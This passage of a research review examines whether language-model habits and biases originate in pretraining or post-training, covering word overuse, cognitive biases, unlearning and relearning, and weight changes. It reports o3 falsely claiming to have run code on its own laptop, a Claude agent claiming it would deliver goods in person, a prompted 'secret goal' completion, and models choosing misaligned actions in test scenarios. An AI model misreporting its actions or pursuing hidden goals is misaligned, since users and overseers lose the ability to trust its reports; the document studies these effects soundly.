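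Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same comparison for GPT-4o, but for Llama it points clearly to post-training. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that a Llama 3.1 base model matched human style best overall.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, suggest that human raters' preferences may explain why tuned models overuse certain words. They had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue about 9,900 medical abstracts. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the tuned version 51.4 times, though the base figure rests on only one or two occurrences, so the exact ratio means little. They then recruited 400 people to choose between pairs of abstracts that differed mainly in how many of the overused words they contained. After they excluded careless raters, 52.4% of choices favoured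 the version with more of these words.

That preference is tiny, but training can magnify it. In reward models, the difference in reward between two texts is usually the logarithm of the odds that one is preferred to the other, which here is $\ln(0.524/0.476)\approx 0.096$. By the earlier formula for the RLHF optimum, training then multiplies the odds of the wordier version by $e^{0.096/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. That is a factor of 2.6 at $\beta=0.1$ and about 120 at $\beta=0.02$. For Llama 3, Meta used direct preference optimization, which trains on the preferences without reinforcement learning but has an optimum of the same form. The calculation applies to whole abstracts, so it can't predict the rate of any one word.

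The evidence on em dashes is thinner. Freeburg (*The Last Fingerprint*, 2026) asked the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B for ten essays each. The base model wrote 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and the tuned model wrote none. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 10.62 per 1,000 words in the main test and 14.03 in much longer essays on three topics. According to Freeburg, models learn to use dashes as dividers by training on web text in Markdown (a simple notation for headings and lists), and post-training then strengthens or weakens the tendency.

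The Llama base model's rate comes from four dashes in 8,186 words, and all four may be from one essay. The rate is well below the average of 3.23 in the eight published human essays that Freeburg counted, so it hardly suggests overuse. GPT-4.1 has no public base model to compare it with, so we can't tell from the figure of 14 whether post-training amplified its use of dashes.

The differences between finished models are more informative. Llama's tuned models wrote no em dashes in about 40,000 words, and the later GPT-5.4 wrote only 1.43 per 1,000 words. Developers can evidently change the rate greatly, though their pretraining data may differ too. Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to refute, since it explains a high rate as amplification and a low one as suppression. Even if the theory is right, the habit comes from the content of the training text, because models learn from next-token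 prediction to use dashes only where the text contains them.

### Swapping the tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses a better design to study errors of judgement. It takes two base models that are normally tuned on different datasets and tunes each of them on both. Models tuned on the same dataset should then share any biases that come from tuning, and models with the same base should share any that come from pretraining.

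Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on Tulu-2 (a collection of conversations) and Flan (a collection of short language tasks). They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, then tested the models for 32 biases known from human psychology. In a test of anchoring, for example, a model chooses what share of a budget to allocate. In one version of the prompt, it must first consider whether the share should be more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the answers with and without that question, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

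The study also compared the base models with their original tuned versions on three of the biases. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure outcome over a better gamble, and belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
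| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Tuning brought out the biases in the first two rows of this table, but the base model largely determined their direction. OLMo and T5 had moved in opposite directions on these rows, and swapping the tuning datasets usually didn't reverse that. Most models built on OLMo still scored below zero, and most built on T5 still scored above it. Someone who saw only the table would probably attribute the biases to the tuning data, because most of them are close to zero in the base models.

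To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. The average was 1.24 for models with the same tuning data and 1.28 for models with different data. Models were therefore about 11% closer together when they shared a base, and about 3% closer when they shared tuning data.

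Pretraining had a larger effect than fine-tuning, but both effects were small, and two models with the same base differed nearly as much as two with different bases. The scores are also noisy. Even averaged over three runs, they correlated only moderately (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5) with those of the original models, which had the same base and tuning data. Part of that difference may come from the training method, since Itzhak and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network to save computing power.

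This experiment can't separate the effects of the training text from those of the training objective. OLMo learned by predicting the next token and T5 mainly by filling in gaps, but they also differ in architecture and training text. Itzhak and colleagues found the same grouping by base model in six fully tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both learned by next-token prediction, so base models can leave different biases even when they share an objective. But this comparison can't detect a bias that next-token prediction produced in every model, because it shows only differences between base models.

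### Biases that grow after pretraining

Studies that follow one model through its training find a larger role for post-training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured bias at four stages of Olmo 3 7B. Total bias rose from 17.8% in the base model to 35.8% after instruction tuning, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. One component, which the paper calls deep bias, was 9.8% in the base model and stayed close to that level, so nearly all the growth was in the other component.

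The pattern depends on the bias. In another Olmo 3 model, *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that age bias in hiring decisions became significantly worse during instruction tuning and hardly changed after that.

Political preferences seem to come even more from post-training. In *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), six of seven base models were close to neutral in their preferences between countries. Alibaba's Qwen learned mostly from Chinese-language text, yet its base version showed no significant preference for China. After post-training, the odds favoured China by about 18 to 1. Baichuan, another Chinese model, also shifted towards China, but not enough to differ significantly from neutral.

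The results for OLMo and T5 show that a neutral base model isn't conclusive on its own. To settle the question, someone could tune Qwen's base model on another company's data and see whether the preference still appeared. But a shift as large as Qwen's would be surprising if Alibaba's post-training had only brought out a hidden tendency, particularly since the other Chinese model changed so little.

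### Word groups in the output layer

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, looked for leftovers in the weights instead of in the models' answers. The last layer of a language model is a large matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The rest of the network produces a list of numbers $h$, and the tokens' scores are

$$z = Wh, \qquad W=\sum_k s_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

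The second formula, called the singular value decomposition, splits the matrix into separate directions. When $h$ points along $v_k$, the tokens with the largest entries in $u_k$ get the biggest boost, and $s_k$ sets its size. Those tokens form a group of words that the model can easily boost together.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, some of these groups contained words that Miyashita considered too offensive to print. These offensive groups were present in both the base and tuned models, although tuning had changed other groups. Gemma 2 2B had no offensive groups, and tuning left its output layer almost unchanged.

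This is good evidence that the groups come from pretraining and survive tuning, but it doesn't show that the tuned model is more likely to use the words, because Miyashita never ran the models. Post-training can change the earlier layers so that $h$ rarely points in the offensive direction, even if $W$ stays the same. The groups may also be a poor guide to ordinary output. Gemma's most tightly clustered group consists of English words spelled as in old printed books, with a long "s" that looks like an "f", but Gemma doesn't normally answer in that spelling.

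There is also a harmless reason for the models to keep the offensive words. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B each use the same matrix to read input tokens and to score output tokens, so they need the rows for offensive words to process messages that contain them. Finding a leftover habit in the models' behaviour would require comparing how often the base and tuned models produce these words in response to the same prompts.

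### Assistants that write as if they were human

Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues list stranger examples. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro, and that it had made mistakes when copying a number from the screen by hand.

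Marks and colleagues attribute language models' expressions of emotion to the human characters that the models learned to simulate in pretraining, and they think models' descriptions of themselves as human arise in the same way. Part of their argument is that later training is unlikely to have produced such language. They know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage expressions of emotion. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did, so training for good performance should have discouraged expressions of panic.

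In their best example, they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model filled in "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI risk, and it is very hard to think of a training task that would reward this answer. But the prompt had already given the model a secret goal, so the example shows where the model found a plausible goal, not that it was pursuing one.

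The argument is weaker for "our ancestors". People normally explain a craving for sugar this way, so the example answers used in instruction tuning could easily contain the phrase, and few raters would object to it. Post-training can pass on a habit by imitation even if nobody means to reward it. It might even have encouraged o3's claims about its laptop, if answers scored better when they included a claim to have checked the result. Marks and colleagues don't report how often these habits appear or how that changes between the base and finished models.

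Pretraining is still the most likely original source, since people, who have bodies and ancestors, wrote nearly all of that text. This is again an effect of the text's content. A model trained to predict only text that machines had written about themselves would presumably describe itself differently.

### Changing the stories about AI

In the experiment described earlier, Tice and colleagues tested the influence of content directly by training models that differed only in the text about AI they learned from. For each of 2,671 test scenarios, they generated thousands of documents in which an AI chose the aligned action and about as many in which it chose the misaligned one. The documents included news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction.

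The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before and after post-training:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | Finished, no system prompt | Finished, "You are an AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% | 41% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 27% | 27% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 13% | 12% |

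Before post-training, the model trained with aligned examples scored 36 percentage points better than the one trained on ordinary text. After post-training, the gap was 22 points without a system prompt and 29 points with a system prompt describing the model as an AI assistant. The second comparison is probably fairer, because the base models' prompts also described them as AIs. Post-training removed between a fifth and two-fifths of the gap, partly because the better model got slightly worse.

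There was also a large gap on 1,503 questions for which Tice and colleagues had generated no documents, with 34 points in the base models and 20 in the finished ones without a system prompt. On the other questions, the model might simply have learned the answers, since the added documents covered the same scenarios.

The comparison with filtered text is more relevant to ordinary assistants, because their developers may not have added such documents. Removing most discussion of AI lowered the base model's rate by 14 points, but it lowered the finished model's rate by only 4 points without a system prompt and 10 with the AI prompt. Ordinary web text about AI therefore had a smaller lasting effect than the headline result suggests.

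Misaligned examples can also have a lasting effect, depending on when they appear in training. Spreading them throughout pretraining didn't make the finished model worse. But when Tice and colleagues added them only in the last tenth of base training, the finished model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time without a system prompt, 10 percentage points more than the ordinary model.

After Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models' rates stayed near their previous level instead of returning to the base models' level. But aligned pretraining did not protect the models against harmful fine-tuning. All four became broadly misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice.

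These results come from one training run per condition, questions with only two possible answers, and post-training without reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 7B, whose post-training recipe Tice and colleagues largely copied, chose the misaligned action only 15% of the time without a system prompt, almost as rarely as their model with aligned examples. Unlike their models, it was pretrained on different text and underwent reinforcement learning, and the study doesn't establish which difference explains its low rate.

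## Experiments on whether fine-tuning removes or covers

To find out whether fine-tuning has erased a behaviour or only suppressed it, researchers train the model on the old behaviour again and measure how quickly it returns, ideally comparing it with a model that never had the behaviour. In small experiments, the old behaviour usually comes back faster than the model learns a new one. But most of these experiments test skills, such as counting or knowing Korean, and a habit like running on past the end of a reply may not work the same way.

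### Counting under a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues used tasks simple enough that they knew exactly what a small network had learned. In one task, the network mostly learned to count the letter "a" in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings that always had one more "b" than "a", so the network could still get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

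The network learned to do roughly this when pretraining had included almost no practice at counting "b". It failed on strings that broke the pattern, and it got worse at its original task. But a simple classifier could still predict the number of "a"s from its intermediate layers. After Jain and colleagues removed 5 to 15 neurons, the network could count "a" again and got worse at counting "b". They call such a small addition a wrapper because it only changes the output, while the old skill keeps running underneath.

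They also retrained the fine-tuned networks to count "a". If pretraining had included plenty of practice with "b", the skill returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. Networks with a wrapper took about 3,000 steps. A network that had only ever learned to count "b" needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates, so the wrapped skill had a moderate head start.

In some conditions, fine-tuning also changed more than the model's outputs. At a tenth of the pretraining learning rate, it sometimes made the old count harder for the classifier to read, while at a hundredth it left the count intact. Lambert's range of learning rates for instruction tuning includes both.

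Jain and colleagues ran a more realistic test on language models trained on simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. A comparison model had never trained on stories with twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, for the only one of three fine-tuning methods that brought the share down to the comparison model's level:

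| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained away, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

By the standard used here, the twists were suppressed, since they came back faster than the comparison model could learn them. All the percentages are consistent with a sample of 16 stories, though, so 81% against 44% may be only 13 stories against 7. The training loss is firmer evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models, to a level the comparison models never reached.

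### The same answers from different networks

The twists may have come back so quickly because the fine-tuning had been imperfect. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested the best possible fine-tuning. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the same English text alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both Korean and English text, until the two models' probabilities barely differed.

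When Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A similar experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result. So even a complete comparison of two models' output probabilities can't show that fine-tuning has erased a skill. The formula for the RLHF optimum can't show this either, because it describes only the model's outputs.

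Lee and colleagues then distilled the same outputs into a randomly initialized network. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen Korean, so the head start must have been in the old weights.

In practice, a developer wouldn't have an English-only model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with standard unlearning methods, which needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. They then distilled the suppressed model into a fresh network. The fresh network relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without Korean.

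Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ is the share of the old weights to discard. The damaged network then trains on the suppressed model's outputs until it has recovered the abilities that it was meant to keep. For Korean, discarding 20% already helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 55%. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing cost.

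That is still most of the compute needed for a pretraining run. The results were also less impressive when Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge from an existing model, Gemma 2 2B. The repaired model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the overall trade-off was no better than with some other methods. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained it too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. Distillation also can't remove abilities that the first model still shows. One unlearning method had left more of the unwanted arithmetic ability in place and done more damage to addition and subtraction, and distilling from that model helped less.

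Developers often distil large models into small ones to save money. This might also remove some leftover habits, but only if the student starts from random weights. The Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 started from models that were already trained, so they could keep whatever those models had learned. A student can also pick up faults that its teacher doesn't have. For example, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped far more often than the model it imitated.

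### Do tuned models drift back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, because pretraining used much more data.

Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so better prediction means shorter files. If a model of limited size has to compress several datasets together, it saves the most space by fitting the largest one well. Now suppose that the model trains on pretraining text, a much smaller alignment dataset, and a third dataset that is smaller still. Ji and colleagues prove that, as the third dataset grows, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens faster than its fit to the pretraining text. Up to a constant, the ratio between the two speeds is

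$$k=\frac{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretraining}}|}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{alignment}}|}$$

With the 550 billion and 4 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues used, $k$ is about 140. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the stiff spring (pretraining) only a little and the soft spring (fine-tuning) a lot.

The theorem's weak point is that it treats all the data as one pool, in which order doesn't matter. Conversations totaling 4 billion tokens would be 0.7% of that pool and would hardly affect the average prediction. Yet a few hundred steps of instruction tuning at the end of training can transform a model's replies. The chat template also separates conversations from pretraining data. Pretraining has taught the model little about what follows the template, so fine-tuning has less to overcome there. Ji and colleagues note that the proof assumes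 a particular distribution of the data, which researchers still need to check.

They also ran two kinds of experiment. In one, they fine-tuned three Llama models on three equal parts of a dataset and saved a version after each part. They then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers (going back) and earlier versions on later versions' answers (going forward). Going back gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on a set of general instructions, the loss was 0.159 going back one version and 0.202 going forward. The closest pair differed by only 0.0002 (0.1719 and 0.1721).

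Ji and colleagues interpret this as resistance to leaving the pretrained state, but the comparison doesn't distinguish that from two other explanations. The models trained to return to an earlier version's behaviour had already had more fine-tuning, including on the examples that shaped the answers they were now imitating. The earlier versions' answers may also have been more predictable, which would lower the loss for any model.

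In the other experiment, the researchers tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. A classifier measured how many of the reviews each model wrote were positive. Models tuned on more positive reviews scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the negative reviews began and ended up lower. Scores levelled off after the initial drop. That drop was faster in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 0.5 billion. It was also faster in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining, which ranged from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens.

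It is hard to explain why more positive training would leave a model with a lower final sentiment score without something like a rebound. But pretraining text contains plenty of positive reviews as well as negative ones, so a model that becomes more negative hasn't necessarily moved back towards its base model. The theorem is about how well a model compresses its datasets, which a sentiment score doesn't measure. Larger models may also learn more from the same few examples, whether those are positive or negative.

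Tice and colleagues trained their finished models further on multiple-choice questions and code, and the models didn't return to the base models' rates of misaligned choices. This counts against a general drift back towards base-model behaviour. Whether further training brings back an old behaviour seems to depend on what the training contains as well as how much pretraining came before.

### How many weights change

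If post-training changed only a few weights, one might expect most of the base model's behaviour to survive. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training, and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged. Instruction tuning left only 6 to 15% unchanged. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained directly from a base model with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, kept 86% of its weights.

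Rounding explains much of this. The models store their weights in the bfloat16 format, which has only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears when the software rounds the result. A weight of 0.05 therefore stays the same unless training moves it by at least about 0.0002, and reinforcement learning usually takes much smaller steps.

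In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with a method suited to this format and found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of the weights unchanged. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changes more weights the longer it runs.

Rounding is only part of the explanation. The training software that Zhu and colleagues examined keeps more precise copies of some of its calculations, so small changes can add up. Separate runs from the same starting model also tended to change the same weights, even with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the overlap between runs was about 0.58, compared with roughly 0.43 by chance. Reinforcement learning mostly left the weights that contribute most to each matrix unchanged, whereas instruction tuning changes them.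 This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning changes a model less.

But changing a small share of the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes spread over nearly every layer, and in the models they checked, the changes could affect almost any direction in a layer's activations. Suppose a token's score is a weighted sum of 4,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and training raises a fifth of the weights by 0.001. The score rises by 800 × 0.001 = 0.8, which multiplies the token's odds by about 2.2. Changes in dozens of earlier layers can add to this. Lazaridis and colleagues removed most of Gemma 4 E4B's loops by switching off three neurons, which is a much smaller change.

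Instruction tuning changes nearly all the weights, yet Lee and colleagues made one model's outputs match another's almost perfectly without removing the first model's knowledge of Korean. So the number of changed weights is a poor guide to whether fine-tuning has erased a behaviour.

### Revealing a skill or adding one

A related question is whether post-training teaches a model anything new or only brings out what it already knows. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on training example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and let $L_{\text{final}}$ be the finished model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length is

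$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L_{\text{final}}\right)$$

This measure estimates how much useful information the model took from the examples by adding up the loss above its final level. Suppose the loss falls from 5 bits to 1 over 1,000 examples. If it drops to 1 right after the tenth example, the total is 10 × 4 = 40 bits. If it falls steadily to the end, the total is about 2,000 bits. A small total suggests that the model already had the skill.

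Experiments suggest that fine-tuning often needs very little information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny share of a model with billions, can close 95% of it. According to *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that uses excess description length, bringing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes takes only a single example.

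Whether a little fine-tuning can bring out a skill depends on the model already having it. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on as few as 29 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The 32B model became substantially better at reasoning, but the 1.5B and 7B models improved little or got worse.

Fine-tuning can also add skills, given enough examples. In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024), pretrained language models with 28 million and 125 million parameters learned to propose legal chess moves and solve chess problems after fine-tuning on 1,000 to 1 million examples. Chess may be unusually easy to learn this way. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the part of a chess model's loss due to limited data shrinks as $D^{-0.68}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. For ordinary language,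 it shrinks as about $D^{-0.28}$. Doubling the data removes 38% of that part in chess but only 18% in language.

Reinforcement learning can appear to add a skill when it only makes a rare behaviour common. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2026), Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues trained small models to multiply 50 numbers, each either +1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples showed the product worked out one number at a time, and the rest gave only the answer. After more than ten million examples, the models still did no better than guessing under greedy decoding, but a few rounds of reinforcement learning raised their accuracy to 100%.

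The models had learned the long method but rarely used it. Let $p$ be the share of long examples. A long solution begins by repeating the first number. A short one gives only the answer, which happens to equal the first number half the time. Once the model has written that number, the chance that more text should follow is

$$\frac{p}{p+\frac{1}{2}(1-p)}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The next token either continues the sequence or is the end token. Greedy decoding continues only if the chance of continuing is above one half, which requires $p>1/3$. At $p=0.25$ that chance is 0.4, so the model stops after one number and is right half the time. When Tsilivis and colleagues varied $p$, they found the threshold at about one third, as this predicts.

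Suppose that each round of reinforcement learning keeps only the correct answers. Long solutions are always correct and short ones are correct half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a long solution. If one solution in four is long at the start, a single round raises the share to 0.4, which is enough for greedy decoding to continue. If only one in a thousand is long, it takes nine rounds for the share to be high enough. For a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning succeeds efficiently as long as the long examples aren't exponentially rare in the length of the input.

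The models had to learn the long method from next-token training, because reinforcement learning sometimes failed when it started too early. Next-token training had given them the right probabilities for their text, but greedy decoding turned these into a habit of stopping too soon, the opposite of running on. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers quickly changed that habit. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3 8B on mathematics problems with a mixture of long and short solutions.

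### From skills to habits

Knowing Korean takes a lot of information, so a network that keeps even part of it has a big advantage over one that starts from nothing. The habit of running on needs very little information, because every assistant already continues a text throughout each reply. The Korean results may therefore be weak evidence about whether fine-tuning erases that habit.

Other behaviours in this report are more like skills. To write a convincing user message, a model has to know how people write, and the behaviour should return noticeably faster if the model has kept that knowledge than if it has lost it. Plot twists are in between, because writing one takes some skill, but a model may also just tend to include them.

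To test whether fine-tuning erases the habit of running on after an answer, researchers could train two base models on almost the same text. In one model's text, pages with questions and answers would continue as they normally do. In the other's, each such page would end right after the answer, so that the model never learned to add anything. Both would then get the same kind of instruction tuning until they ran on equally rarely, say once in 1,000 replies. The researchers would then train copies of each model on 1, 2, 4, 8 or more replies that run on, and count how often each copy ran on with new prompts. Fine-tuning would have only suppressed the habit if the model that originally had it needed far fewer examples to start running on again, say 20 rather than 2,000, and would have erased it if both models needed about the same number.

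The excess description length could serve as the measure. If both models produce the extra text at a rate of one in 1,000, encoding it in the first example takes about 10 bits for either model, because $\log_2 1000\approx 10$. Any advantage from the old habit would appear as a faster drop in the bits needed for later examples. The total might be only a few dozen bits, so the experiment would need many repetitions. Donoway and colleagues warn that learning a new format causes a quick early improvement that shouldn't be confused with learning a skill, and running on may be mostly about format.

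The experiments with Korean and plot twists come closest to this, because both include a model that never had the behaviour. *Bits That Count* comes close in another way, by varying what models already knew and measuring how much information they needed on tasks including instruction following, arithmetic and reading. But an assistant goes through much broader training than the story models did, including rewards that directly penalise bad replies. A test of running on could use base models as small as the 100-million-parameter ones that Lee and colleagues used, but their post-training would need to resemble an assistant's.
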